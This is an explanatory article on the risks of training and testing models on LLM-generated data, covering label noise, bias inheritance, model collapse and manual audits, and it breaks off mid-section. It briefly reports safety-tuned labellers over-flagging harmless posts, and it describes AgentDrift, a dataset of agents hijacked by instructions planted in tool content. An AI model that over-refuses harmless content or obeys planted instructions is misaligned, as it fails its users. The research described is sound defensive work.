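# The risk of trusting LLM-generated data without inspecting it

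## What a language-model data pipeline is and what can go wrong in it

Synthetic data is text, code, labels or ratings that a language model writes and people use as data. Developers use most of it to train other language models. They also turn it into tests, and some researchers use it in place of answers from human respondents. The model that writes the data is the generator. When a second model learns to imitate it, engineers call the generator the teacher and the second model the student.

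*A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the growth of synthetic data to the high cost and shrinking supply of real data. A generator can produce thousands of examples in the time a person needs to write a handful, which is also why so few people read them. Zhang and colleagues found that most evaluations judge generated data indirectly. Researchers train a model on the data and check whether its score on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) improves. This benchmark result is a proxy score, a measurable number that stands in for the quality the developer wants. It can rise while the data contains faults that no benchmark question tests for.

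The direct method is an audit, in which people check a defined sample against written criteria and record what they find. This gives an error rate, the share of items that fail a criterion. The pattern of the errors matters as much as the rate. If a generator gets one sum in twenty wrong, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, the errors are random and many partly cancel. If it always rounds down, the error is systematic, and a student model trained on ten times as much of the data will still learn to round down.

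### The stages of a pipeline

A data pipeline is the chain of prompts and programs that turns a small amount of human material into a large dataset. Most pipelines start from seeds, which are hand-written examples or source documents that show the generator what the builders want. These seeds can introduce errors. If the builders wrote every seed in tidy English about topics that interest computer scientists, the generator is unlikely to produce a badly spelled question about a tax form.

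The next part of the pipeline is the prompt, the instruction text that goes to the generator along with the seeds. Prompts that look clear to their author are often ambiguous. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a technical report from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes an example from making legal training data for a large open model. NVIDIA's engineers asked Qwen, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to find particular types of clause in contracts. For seven types, including exclusivity and non-disparagement clauses, accuracy was low, so the engineers wrote longer prompts based on a handbook for labelling contracts. Presumably the short prompts had not defined precisely which clauses belonged to each type.

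The generator, a language model, then produces text that is likely to follow from what came before, but likely text can be false. When the prompt calls for a fact the model lacks, the model tends to produce something believable instead, such as a plausible date or a court case that never happened. Researchers call this hallucination. The raw output then goes to a parser, a separate program that splits it into fields such as question and answer and can have bugs. If the generator adds a second question where the parser expects the first answer to end, the two items run together, even though every sentence in them may be fine.

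Some data also needs quality labels. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example responses, can use items that contain only a request and a response. Preference data contains pairs or sets of responses labelled better and worse, and training on it pushes a model towards the better ones. The labels often come from a judge, which is a language model that grades, labels or accepts items. A judge can label items wrongly, and this is more likely when the same model generated them. Qwen wrote much of NVIDIA's legal data and also checked the answers to one set of questions about US federal regulations. A model that misreads a regulation when writing an item may well make the same mistake when checking it. A parser must also extract the ratings from the judge's output, and a bug in handling ratings put wrong scores into UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset.

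A filter is any automatic rule or judge that keeps some items and drops the rest. NVIDIA translated its safety examples into six languages, translated them back into English, and dropped every example whose similarity to the original fell below 0.8. That removed roughly 10–15% of the examples in each language. Staff then checked the highest- and lowest-scoring translations by hand and confirmed that the filter was catching clear failures. This check was sensible, but a filter with a cut-off makes most of its mistakes close to the cut-off, and staff did not check the translations there.

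Developers usually train on a mix of datasets, and *Data Optimization for LLMs* (Wu, 2026) lists the proportions of the mix among the critical determinants of a model's performance. Mixing can multiply an error, because some datasets are used more than once. The data table in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) lists two passes over a synthetic set of questions and answers about code and six over one set of SFT examples, so the student model is trained on any error in the second set six times. Mixing also hides where an item came from, unless someone kept its provenance, which is the record of the model, prompt, version and filter that produced it.

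The last stage is using the data, where the classic error is to let test questions leak into training. NVIDIA took some of its seeds from the training questions of public benchmarks and kept the test questions out. When its engineers added the resulting data to a training run, the score on GPQA, a benchmark of hard science questions, rose from 30.8 to 41.9. The model may have learned more science, or it may have adapted to the style of the questions, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

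### Self-Instruct and Alpaca

Much of this was already visible in *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, December 2022), whose pipeline many later projects copied. *Self-Instruct* started from GPT-3, an OpenAI model that could continue a text but had not learned to follow instructions. The researchers and their labmates wrote 175 tasks, each an instruction with one worked example. A program drew eight instructions at a time, six from the human set and two from the model's earlier output, and used them to prompt GPT-3 for more. GPT-3 then wrote an input and an output for each new instruction.

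When GPT-3 generated examples for detecting grammar errors, it usually wrote grammatical sentences, so a student model would have seen few errors. The researchers fixed this skew by having GPT-3 choose the answer first and then write an input to fit it, for tasks with a short list of possible answers.

The filters were simple. The program kept a new instruction only if its word overlap with every existing one was below a threshold. It threw out instructions containing words such as "image" or "graph" because the model could handle only text, though this rule would also discard a question about graph theory. It also removed duplicates, identical inputs with conflicting outputs, instructions that were too long or too short, and outputs that repeated the input. None of these rules checked whether an answer was correct. The filtering left 52,445 instructions, about 300 for every human-written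 seed, with a total of 82,439 worked examples.

Wang and colleagues then read a sample of their data, a step many later projects skipped. One of them took 200 random instructions, with one example each, and checked every part. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases, the input suited the instruction in 79%, and the output was correct and acceptable in 58%. Only 54% of the items were valid in every part. Most of the errors were in the outputs, so someone who skimmed only the instructions would have overestimated the quality of the dataset.

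Yet training on this data improved GPT-3, whose score for overlap with reference answers rose from 6.8 to 39.9 on 119 tasks it had not seen. The researchers' explanation is that even the faulty examples mostly had the right format or were partly correct. That is plausible, because untrained GPT-3 tended to produce irrelevant, repetitive text and run on too long, and training on a wrong answer of the right length can still correct that. The errors still limited performance. Human ratings barely improved beyond 16,000 instructions, but a model trained on the same instructions and inputs, with outputs rewritten by a better model, did 10% better.

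Three months later a Stanford group did the whole thing again for less than $600, and generating the data took less than $500 of that. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, used the same 175 seeds, a simpler pipeline and a stronger generator, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, and got 52,000 examples. They used these for supervised fine-tuning of LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta. In a blind comparison by five of the authors, the student won 90 times and its teacher 89. The announcement gives that count, and the cost, but no error rate for the data. It does warn that the student hallucinates, with the example of a reply that names Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania. (Dodoma replaced it in 1974.)

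Volunteers later checked the Alpaca data, partly by hand and partly with rules, and published a corrected version called AlpacaDataCleaned. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) lists the known faults in the original: hallucinations, merged instructions, empty outputs, wrong answers, nonsensical instructions, and requests for images that a text model cannot draw. In *Donkii* (2023), Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues paired 300 Alpaca items that were absent from the cleaned version with similar items from it. Three annotators agreed that 146 of the 300 original items contained a clear error. The sample shows what kinds of fault Alpaca contained, but not how common they were overall, because the volunteers had already changed or removed every item in it. Of the 146 items, 77 contained noise, such as stray placeholder text or an instruction copied into the output. Another 29 called for something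 a text-only model does not have, such as a picture or a web browser.

One of those items is a request to summarize a *New York Times* article at a given web address. The generator could not open web pages, but its output describes an article that "looks at the growing impact of AI on the world today", which anyone could guess from the address. Another item is a request for the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11. The output correctly adds them to 34, then divides by 5 and gets 6.4 instead of 6.8. A line of code can find every empty output in a dataset, and a calculator can catch the wrong mean. The article summary is harder to catch because it reads well, and the only clue is that the generator could not open the article.

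### How much current training relies on generated data

Generators have improved a lot since then, so 54% is not a good guide to a dataset made in 2026. Current models can average five numbers correctly, and many can open web pages. The amount of generated data has grown even faster than its quality. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of open models whose data supplier, DatologyAI, generated over 8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of synthetic text and code. The largest model trained on 17 trillion tokens from a mix of 20 trillion. If all the synthetic data went into that mix, it made up about two fifths of the total. About 6.5 trillion of the synthetic tokens came from rephrasing existing web pages, for instance as questions and answers. Most of the synthetic data therefore has a human source, though rephrasing can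 still introduce errors.

At 250 words a minute, one person could read all of Self-Instruct, roughly 3 million words, in about five working weeks. Eight trillion tokens would take the same person about 200,000 years of full-time work.

NVIDIA used generated data at nearly every step of building its model. Filtered and synthetic web text together made up about 49% of the data in the first phase of pretraining, the long initial stage in which a model learns from general text. NVIDIA does not report the synthetic share separately. For later training, it used about 370,000 conversations in which DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese open model, acted as an agent carrying out tasks on a computer's command line. Other conversations also had a simulated user. Commercial laboratories disclose less, but Anthropic lists "synthetic data generated by other models" among the training sources in its June 2026 system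 card for Claude Fable 5.

The most extreme case so far is SYNTH, an open, entirely synthetic pretraining corpus built from 50,000 Wikipedia articles. *It's All Training* (2026) reports good results from it. One model trained on SYNTH declined to answer for about 67% of the entities outside its source articles, compared with 7% for a similar model trained on web text. Generated data can therefore be better than the data it replaces, at least when its builders design it to avoid a particular fault.

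A better generator mostly improves one stage of the pipeline, though. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used a recent Qwen model to write SFT responses and instructed it to include three made-up facts whenever a request touched on the model's identity: its name was Cato, its home laboratory was DLAB, and the Model Raising Team had created it. The facts were markers for a check that was later abandoned, but they remain in the released data, and a model that someone else fine-tunes on it may well introduce itself as Cato. Qwen followed its instructions correctly, and a stronger model would have inserted the facts more reliably.

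### What each use demands of the data

How much these problems matter depends on what the data is for. Training data can be quite bad and still useful, as Self-Instruct showed, provided the errors are scattered and the student model mainly needs to learn what form its answers should take. Errors that all skew the data in the same direction are a greater concern. So is training models on other models' output over several generations, which can cause a progressive loss of skill known as model collapse.

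Test data has far less room for error than training data, because mistakes in the answer key don't average out. If 50 of 1,000 answers in a generated test are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%, and a model that shares the generator's misconceptions can score higher. A buyer can then learn very little from a two-point gap between two good models, so an error rate that would be excellent in a training set can make a test useless for comparing them.

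Simulated people need another standard. When a researcher has a language model answer a survey as a thousand imaginary voters, most of the answers can't be checked against a correct one, and any one of them may sound like something a voter would say. The data is good enough if the thousand together resemble the population, with the same spread of opinion, the same odd combinations of views and the same share of people who don't know. If all thousand were sensible moderates, a check that looks at one answer at a time would miss the problem. Simulated users in training data raise a similar problem, since an agent that has practised only on patient customers with clear requests has had no practice with impatient customers or unclear requests.

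## How errors and biases in generated data reach the trained model

The error rate of a dataset is a poor guide to how much the errors will harm a model trained on it. A student model can learn the right rule from data with a fifth of its labels wrong if the errors are spread evenly, but it can learn the wrong rule from data with fewer than 2% wrong if they are concentrated on one kind of item.

### Random and systematic errors with two labels

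Suppose a company uses a language model to label customer messages as urgent or not urgent, then trains a classifier on those labels. Suppose also that 70% of messages reporting a failed payment are truly urgent, but nothing in the text distinguishes them from the other 30%. The most accurate rule is then to mark every failed-payment message as urgent, which is right 70% of the time.

If the labeller flips 20% of the labels at random, then of every 100 reports, 56 of the 70 urgent ones keep their label and 6 of the other 30 are wrongly labelled urgent. That leaves 62 labelled urgent, still a majority, so the best rule does not change. In general, if a share q of the items is truly urgent and the labeller flips a share p of the labels at random, the share labelled urgent is p + (1 − 2p)q. As long as p is below one half, this is above one half exactly when q is.

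Flipping 20% of the labels shrinks the majority's lead over 50% from 20 points to 12, so the student needs more examples to detect it. For the majority to be two standard errors above 50%, the student needs about 21 examples with clean labels, 65 with 20% flips and 620 with 40%. With 50% flips, the labels carry no information, so more data doesn't help.

Suppose instead that the labeller is accurate except on messages that report a serious fault in polite language. There are 500 of these among 10,000 training messages, 350 of them are urgent, and the labeller marks half of the 350 as not urgent. Only 175 labels, or 1.75%, are wrong. But only 175 of the 500 polite messages are now labelled urgent, so the rule that best fits the data is to mark every polite message as not urgent. The student gets 350 of the 500 wrong, compared with 150 if the labels had been correct. More data from the same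 labeller would not help. In an audit that reported only the overall error rate, this dataset would score more than ten times better than the one with random flips.

### What wrong labels cost in practice

*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (Khan and Misri, 2026) describes training Laya, a small classifier that reads a message and a question with fixed answer options, then returns a probability for each option. A Qwen model wrote 2,818 training rows and 1,065 test items about things like support topics, hardware faults and urgency. The same model then screened the rows by reading each message without its intended answer, and a row was kept only if the model picked that answer again. Training on all the rows raised Laya's accuracy from 69.4% to 86.9%.

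Khan and Misri then damaged the training labels in two ways and left the test labels unchanged. Symmetric noise replaced a label with any of the other options at random. Confusable-pair noise always replaced a given label with the same wrong option, the one that models trained on clean labels ranked as most likely. For example, it relabeled login questions as password questions. For comparison, they also used the damaged labels to train a simple classifier based on word and character counts.

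| Wrong labels | Laya's accuracy | Change in points (before rounding) | Word-count classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% | – | 85.9% |
| 10%, symmetric | 86.7% | −0.2 | 82.8% |
| 20%, symmetric | 83.5% | −3.4 | 79.1% |
| 40%, symmetric | 78.1% | −8.7 | 66.4% |
| 20%, confusable-pair | 79.4% | −7.4 | 75.8% |

At the same 20% error rate, confusable-pair errors lowered Laya's score by more than twice as much as scattered (symmetric) ones. Khan and Misri estimate that the full set was as useful as about 1,098 clean rows with 20% symmetric noise, and about 455 with 20% confusable-pair noise. With half the rows, 20% symmetric noise lowered the score by 5.6 points instead of 3.4, which fits the calculation above that random errors do less harm when there is more data to outweigh them.

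Confusable-pair noise does a lot of harm even when 80% of the labels in every class are right, because it can change the most likely label for ambiguous messages. A clear login question should still be classified correctly. But suppose a vague message is a login question with probability 55% and a password question with probability 45%. If a fifth of login labels become password labels, and a fifth of password labels go to some third topic, the message gets the login label 44% of the time and the password label 47% of the time. The most likely label has changed from login to password, and this happens first for messages that were already close calls.

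Every result for noisy data comes from one fine-tuning run with one seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. Four clean runs on the full set agreed to within about 0.1 points, but two clean runs on a fifth of the rows differed by 2.3. The 10% noise looks harmless, but the 95% interval for its effect runs from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.4, so it may still have done real harm. Khan and Misri also chose the confusable pairs from the clean models' mistakes on the test items, which may exaggerate the gap between the two kinds of noise.

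A more basic limit is that one Qwen model wrote both the training rows and the test items, so a student can gain points by learning Qwen's mistakes. To gauge the remaining errors, Khan and Misri had a model from another family label the test items. It disagreed with Qwen on 3.5% of them. When it disagreed on a question with named options, it chose the confusable partner in 16 of 33 cases, or 48%, compared with the 27% expected from a random choice among the wrong options. The sample is small, but it suggests that real labellers' mistakes are more like swaps within confusable pairs than symmetric errors. A 3.5% error rate would lower Laya's score by about 0.1 points if the errors were symmetric and 1.3 if they followed the pairs. Khan and Misri also cite NoiseBench, an earlier test in which models that find names in text coped considerably worse with real labelling errors than with simulated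 ones.

An error probably does less harm in a worked solution than in a single label. If one line of arithmetic in a ten-line solution is wrong, the student model can still learn from the other nine how to set out a problem. Self-Instruct's faulty outputs helped GPT-3 in much the same way. The harm is presumably no longer limited when the errors share a pattern, for example if every solution skips the check of units.

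### Labellers that err in one direction

Labelling errors often share a pattern. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how online platforms use language models against abuse, describes a 2025 comparison of models as labellers. Flan-T5 and OPT-IML, two older models trained to follow instructions, applied the label "abusive" too rarely. LLaMA-2-Chat and GPT-3.5, which were also trained using human feedback, applied it too often. The researchers traced the underuse to training data with few abusive examples and the overuse to safety training that favours caution. Each model erred in the same direction across several datasets and prompts, so rewording the prompt is unlikely to correct the bias.

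Suppose a labeller misses 30% of abusive posts and never flags a harmless one. A post that is 60% likely to be abusive then gets the abusive label only 42% of the time, so a well-trained student model will classify it as harmless. The abusive label becomes the more common one only when the likelihood reaches about 71% (0.7 × 0.71 is about 0.5). The student therefore makes the wrong decision on every post that is between 50% and 71% likely to be abusive, however large the training set.

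Using several labellers can help with some of this. Kath and colleagues report that Horych and colleagues (2025) had three models vote on whether sentences showed media bias, which produced 48,330 labels. Classifiers trained on those labels beat the models that supplied them by 5–9% on a standard measure of classification quality. This can happen because voting and training both average out errors that the labellers make independently, but neither removes an error that most of them share. For example, three models with cautious safety training would probably all flag a harmless joke.

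Generators can also distort the text itself. Another study in the survey found that models asked to explain why a post was toxic often cleaned up the language and left out the offensive words. Training on such explanations would give a student model few examples of the words it most needs to recognise.

A model's answers to questions of value can lean away from those of the people it is standing in for, even though such questions often have no correct label. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared model and human answers to survey questions about subjects such as politics, media and religion, with the model told which culture to answer for. The model's answers differed significantly from the human ones, and the difference was larger for Arabic and Chinese culture than for Portuguese and Spanish.

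### Bias inheritance

That comparison was part of a larger study, presented at the language-technology conference ACL in July 2026. Li and colleagues studied what happens to a model trained on socially biased LLM output, an effect they call bias inheritance. Their main model, Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both generated the data and was trained on it. They fine-tuned it on mixtures containing 0%, 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% generated data. For gender, the real data was biographies of people in six professions, including nurses, professors and software engineers. For culture, the real data was the survey questions.

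The prompts produced six types of bias. Some prompts described one person, while others described two and asked for a biography of "the outstanding one". Both kinds could state one trait, such as gender, state several, such as age, gender and culture, or only imply traits through a name such as João. A separate, neutral prompt asked only for the biography of a nurse or an architect.

Li and colleagues tested the students on ten tasks. Three concerned gender: naming a person's profession from a biography, choosing a candidate to hire and recommending a salary. The other seven concerned culture. One was story writing, and the rest were detecting offensive language, hate speech, spam, vulgarity, bias and abuse.

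With every type of prompt and every share of generated data, the student models became more accurate on biographies of men and less accurate on biographies of women. The salaries they recommended rose for both men and women, but rose more for men in almost every condition. Prompts that compared two people generally did more damage than prompts about one. In hiring, the student models picked candidates with Spanish names more often than before and candidates with Arabic names less often.

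The neutral prompt did not prevent gaps between men and women, and in hiring it led to the widest ones. When the prompt left gender open, Llama wrote more biographies of women than of men in five of the six professions. Li and colleagues attribute the growing gap to this imbalance, but having more biographies of women does not obviously explain why accuracy fell for women. The content of those biographies may have mattered more than their number. Someone who had only counted the men and women in this dataset would probably have worried about accuracy for men instead.

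The cultural results show that a benchmark can miss the damage if its tasks aren't closely related to the bias. Accuracy on tasks such as spam and hate-speech detection generally improved when 10% or 20% of the training data was generated. On tasks closer to the bias, such as detecting misogyny, homophobia and insults, accuracy dropped even at small generated shares and kept dropping as the share grew. Some of this drop may have come from having fewer real examples, since the training set stayed the same size as the generated share increased.

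The direction of the bias varied between models. In a larger experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Li and colleagues replaced half of 89,600 real biographies with generated ones. Recommended salaries fell for men and rose for women, and women made up a larger share of the recommended hires. They suspect that the model's earlier training for fairness was responsible. Four Qwen models showed the same pattern as Llama, and the salary gap generally widened with model size. A 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model showed the opposite pattern. A builder therefore can't assume that a bias measured in one model will take the same form in another, or that a bigger model will be less biased.

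Li and colleagues tried three remedies:

- **A warning** in front of each generated text that it may contain bias. This worked best on simple classification, and less well on hiring decisions or questions of culture.
- **Masking**, which replaced words such as "Arabic" or "she" with a blank or a neutral term. It helped most when only 5% of the data was generated. Removing the word leaves the rest of a stereotyped biography in place.
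- **An extra penalty in training** for any distance between the average internal representation of the generated texts and that of the real ones. This did best on salaries and hiring, though with half the data generated it still fell slightly short for some bias types. Two sets of texts can also have the same average and differ in every other way.

None of the three did particularly well when the real and generated data contained identical survey questions and only the answers differed. That is worrying because most labelling errors also affect only the answer. Some inherited traits leave even less evidence in the data. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait of its teacher from data with no visible connection to that trait.

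The researchers also repeated the cycle over several rounds, each time drawing 3,600 real examples and mixing in generated ones at a share of 50%. Over the rounds, recommended salaries rose for men and fell for women. Accuracy on the biographies eventually fell for both groups.

### Model collapse

Repeated training on generated data can do damage even when the generator has no bias. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., *Nature*, 2024) found that indiscriminate training on model output causes irreversible defects, in which the tails of the original data, meaning its rare cases, disappear. The paper calls this model collapse.

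Yarin Gal, one of the paper's authors, told Communications of the ACM that a generator produces a finite number of texts, so some rare things will be missing from them by chance. If a phrase occurs in one text in 500, a batch of 1,000 generated texts has about a 13% chance of not containing it. A model trained only on a batch without the phrase has no example of it, so later generations are likely to lack it too.

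The simplest case that can be worked out in full is a bell curve, or Gaussian, which is defined by its mean and variance (the square of its typical spread). We draw M values from the real curve and fit a new curve to them by maximum likelihood, the standard method of choosing the curve that makes the observed values most probable. We then discard those values, draw M more from the fitted curve, fit again, and keep repeating the process.

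Each fit is slightly too narrow on average, because the method measures spread around the sample's mean, and a sample always lies closer to its own mean than to the true one. After one fit to M points, the expected variance is (1 − 1/M) times the original. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) recovers this textbook result as a special case. After n generations, the expected variance is (1 − 1/M)^n times the original. With M = 100, it falls by 1% per generation and is about 37% of the original after 100 generations.

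The tails shrink far more than the variance does. A value at least three standard deviations above the mean turns up about once in 740 draws from the original curve, but a value that high turns up only about once in 3 million draws from a curve with the same mean and 37% of the variance. The mean also moves a little at random with each fit, and after 100 generations it is typically about 0.8 of an original standard deviation from where it started.

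Dividing by M − 1 instead of M, a well-known correction to the maximum-likelihood formula, keeps the expected variance constant but does not prevent the collapse. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) proves that the variance still goes to zero. The random changes multiply, so a 50% rise followed by a 50% fall leaves 75% of the original variance, even though the two changes average to zero. The variance therefore shrinks in most runs, while a few runs with very large variance keep the average up. *Context Collapse* (2026) adds that the variance does survive if the number of samples grows faster than linearly with the number of generations.

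### Keeping the real data

All of this assumes that each generation's data replaces the previous generation's. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) pointed out that developers usually keep their real data and add generated text to it. In their experiments, models trained on this accumulated mixture did not collapse.

The theory supports them. Turgeman and Tirer proved that if the 100 real values stay in the pool and every later generation only adds to it, the expected variance never falls below 1 − 2/100, or 98% of the original. When each generation replaced the previous one instead, the expected variance was down to 37% of the original after 100 generations and still falling.

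*Context Collapse* has a similar result for linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of inputs. With 10 inputs and 111 examples per generation, its formulas give an expected error of 0.1 after the first fit, in units of the noise variance. If each generation's data replaces the previous data, the error grows by 0.1 per generation and reaches 10 after 100. If the data accumulates, the error levels off at about 0.16.

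Later work has extended this to other kinds of model. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists proofs that mixing clean and synthetic data reduces collapse in half a dozen families of statistical models. Turgeman and Tirer considered the more realistic case in which some new real data arrives in every round but nobody can tell it apart from the generated data. In that case, any fixed share of real data, however small, eventually brings the fitted curve back to the true one, but this can take a long time. Once more than half of each new batch is generated, the estimate of the mean improves more slowly than it would with real data alone, and more slowly still as the generated share rises.

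*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), however, warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data can still perform worse than one trained on the real data alone. Yunzhen Feng, a researcher at New York University, told Communications of the ACM that a naive mixture of real and synthetic data can reach similar performance but needs much more data, and therefore more computing and money.

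Much of the disagreement about model collapse is over what the term means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers and found eight definitions. Some researchers count any loss compared with training on real data, while others require the error to grow without limit. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment was right by its own definition to report a collapse, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues were right by theirs to take the same graph as evidence that accumulating data prevents one.

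Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the accumulation paper, conclude that catastrophic failure is unlikely as long as the training data still includes real data. They expect models to lose rare cases, but say that nobody knows how many or how fast. The proofs about accumulation mostly concern average error, and a model can do well on average and still lose a dialect that one person in 10,000 speaks. Sanmi Koyejo, one of Schaeffer's co-authors, told Communications of the ACM that minority groups could disappear from the data this way, and that few people have studied the problem. Gal also does not regard collapse as an imminent disaster, and the two camps disagree less than the headlines of 2024 suggested. A developer who keeps the original data, and either keeps adding more or removes bad items before each round, has little reason to fear total collapse.

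The reassuring proofs, however, assume that the generator's only fault is the randomness of a finite sample. Suppose every generator also writes numbers that are on average one unit lower than those it learned from. If half of each new batch is real, the average error settles at one unit rather than shrinking to zero. If only a tenth is real, it settles at nine units, and with no new real data it keeps growing. When Li and colleagues ran repeated rounds, the gap between men's and women's salaries widened even though half the data in each round was real.

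## Reading samples to find out what kinds of error there are

Errors that share a pattern do the most harm to a student model, and automatic checks tend to miss them. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports an audit of document pages that people, not a model, had labelled. A common automatic method trains a model on the labels and flags those the model gives low confidence. Where the labellers had repeatedly made the same mistake, the model learned it and gave it high confidence. The method caught only 10.5–22.8% of the wrong labels that human readers found. However, the reading took seven people about two years.

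Someone generating data rarely needs to read that many samples, at least at first. The first reading is meant to produce a list of the kinds of error the pipeline makes, with an example of each and a guess at its cause. A few dozen samples are usually enough to show the common kinds.

### From a written standard to a fresh batch

Reading samples starts with a written description of a good item. Without one, readers tend to accept whatever looks normal, and after fifty items their idea of normal comes from the data. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *What is the best approach for generating synthetic data?*, advise people generating test requests for an application to first list the ways requests vary, then write 20 combinations by hand. For a recipe app, one combination might be vegan, Italian and multi-step. A model then produces more combinations, and a separate prompt turns each one into a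 request.

The next step is a small pilot. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* recommends sending 10 to 100 messages to a model and revising the prompt in response to the mistakes before trying anything more elaborate. Husain and Shankar suggest collecting roughly 100 varied records of the application's use. They advise the builder to annotate at least 30 personally and to keep reviewing until they learn nothing new from further records. These numbers are rules of thumb, but starting small saves money, because fixing a vague prompt takes a few minutes after 100 items, while after a million it also means paying to generate the data again.

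The reader needs to see each item whole, with its seed, prompt, raw output, parsed fields, label and score. In an example from Husain and Shankar, the combination of vegan, Italian and multi-step becomes a request for a "dairy-free lasagna recipe" that the cook can prepare the day before. The request seems fine until it is compared with its "vegan" label, because a dairy-free lasagna can contain beef. If the app suggested a beef recipe, a test that relied on the label would mark it wrong even though it met the user's request.

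The reader describes each fault in their own words and groups the descriptions into categories later. Someone who starts with the categories "wrong", "unclear" and "off-topic" will put the lasagna example in one of them and lose the useful detail that the request dropped a condition. Social scientists call the note-taking open coding and the later grouping axial coding. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026), a study of models that read text from images, applied both to 1,000 errors. GPT-5.2 drafted the notes, which came to 415 distinct descriptions. People reviewed every change it proposed, and a human expert then grouped the descriptions into the final error types. For a pilot of 100 items, one person can do all of this in an afternoon.

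Grouping the notes by probable cause is useful because the repair depends on the cause. A summary of a web page the generator could not open and a description of a photograph nobody supplied look different, but both arise because the prompt allowed impossible tasks, and adding one sentence to the prompt may prevent both. Two wrong answers can look identical but need different repairs if one came from the generator and the other from the parser.

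A good error type is also specific. In *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding* (2026), a language model marked passages that it classified as using a certain criterion to justify an evaluation. One researcher reread 60 marked passages for each criterion and found that many of the wrongly marked ones discussed the criterion itself, for instance by debating whether it was relevant. The researchers named this error type "meta-discussion". A builder can add an instruction about meta-discussion to the next prompt, which is hard to do with a label as general as "false positive".

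Two readers will disagree about some items, and their disagreements show where the written standard is vague. For *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), two of the researchers independently read the same 43 programs, some by students and some by a model. After discussing their differences, they wrote a codebook that defined eight kinds of logic error, with rules for telling similar ones apart. They then divided the remaining programs between them. They did not know whether a student or a model had written each program, so this could not influence their judgement of whether a student might plausibly have made the mistake.

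The builder then changes the prompt, the parser or the rules and reads a batch of new items. Regenerating the old items would show whether the old faults are gone, but a new instruction can cause new ones. For example, a prompt that forbids tasks involving web pages may well produce a series of items that apologize for being unable to open them.

### Rewriting the rules for AgentDrift

Pinjari and Saint-Germain (2026) threw away the first draft of their dataset because it was so bad. Their paper, *AgentDrift*, describes 12,536 generated records of software agents using tools such as email and online banking. In some records, the agent reads text in which an attacker has planted an instruction. A label on each step marks whether the agent was serving the user, had just read a planted instruction, or was carrying one out. A Llama model wrote each record and its labels together.

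The first prompt described the labels loosely. When the researchers inspected the output, they found that fewer than one in ten labels on attacked records were correct. They rewrote the prompt with explicit rules. For example, if the agent obeys the attacker to the end, the record must have one to three normal steps, then one step containing the planted instruction, then a "hijacked" label on every remaining step. A program could check this order, and it never rejected a record for breaking it.

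Labels in the right order can still be false, so readers audited 1,200 records, 200 from each of six categories, with every field visible. They counted a record as correct only if every label in it was correct, and 99.6% passed. Most of the errors were steps labelled "hijacked" in which the agent's action was only loosely connected to the planted instruction. The readers used the same definitions as the generator, so the audit is strong evidence that the generator followed those definitions but weaker evidence that they were well chosen.

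Reading samples also settled a conflict between two automatic checks. The same Llama model had reviewed all the records, and it rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 in a class of innocent requests that were meant to look suspicious. The program that checked label order had passed all of them. The model's one-sentence reasons for its verdicts showed that it had rejected the requests for their suspicious wording. The human readers agreed with the labels. If the researchers had used the model as a filter, they would have deleted almost the entire class.

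### Choosing what to read

Some of the items should be chosen at random, because only a random sample shows what the data is typically like. But random reading finds rare faults slowly. If 3% of items share a fault, a sample of 30 has about a 60% chance of containing even one, and a reader who sees only one will probably dismiss it as a one-off. It therefore makes sense to spend part of the time reading items that are more likely to have faults.

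The samples with the highest and lowest values of each score are a good place to start, because they are more informative than mediocre responses with middling scores. A terrible response with a top score, for example, means that something is broken. Sorting by length is just as quick. The shortest items include empty outputs and refusals, while the longest include items that the parser ran together, text that repeats itself and answers cut off mid-sentence by the generator's length limit.

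It also helps to read items whose fields should agree but don't, such as a high score beside a harsh comment, or an answer key that differs from the worked solution. A random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing a category that makes up 1% of the data, which is a reason to draw equal numbers from each category, as Pinjari and Saint-Germain did. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* recommends finding out how a collection was put together, because each kind of source has its own typical defects. For a generated dataset, that means reading some items from every prompt, generator and seed source.

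Items picked because they look suspicious will make the dataset seem worse than it is. The reader should keep them apart from the randomly chosen items and use only the random ones to estimate the error rate.

### UltraFeedback and Notus

Sorting by score exposed the bug that had put wrong scores into UltraFeedback. The dataset contains about 64,000 prompts, each with several responses from different models. GPT-4 rated each response for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, wrote a critique of it, and gave it an overall score out of 10. A team at the AI company Hugging Face used the overall scores to decide which responses were better, and trained a small chat model called Zephyr on those comparisons.

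In late 2023, staff at Argilla, a company that makes data-annotation software, opened the dataset in their own viewer and sorted the preferred responses by rating, highest first. Many of the top-rated responses were poor. When the staff added GPT-4's critiques to the display, they found scathing comments beside scores of 10.

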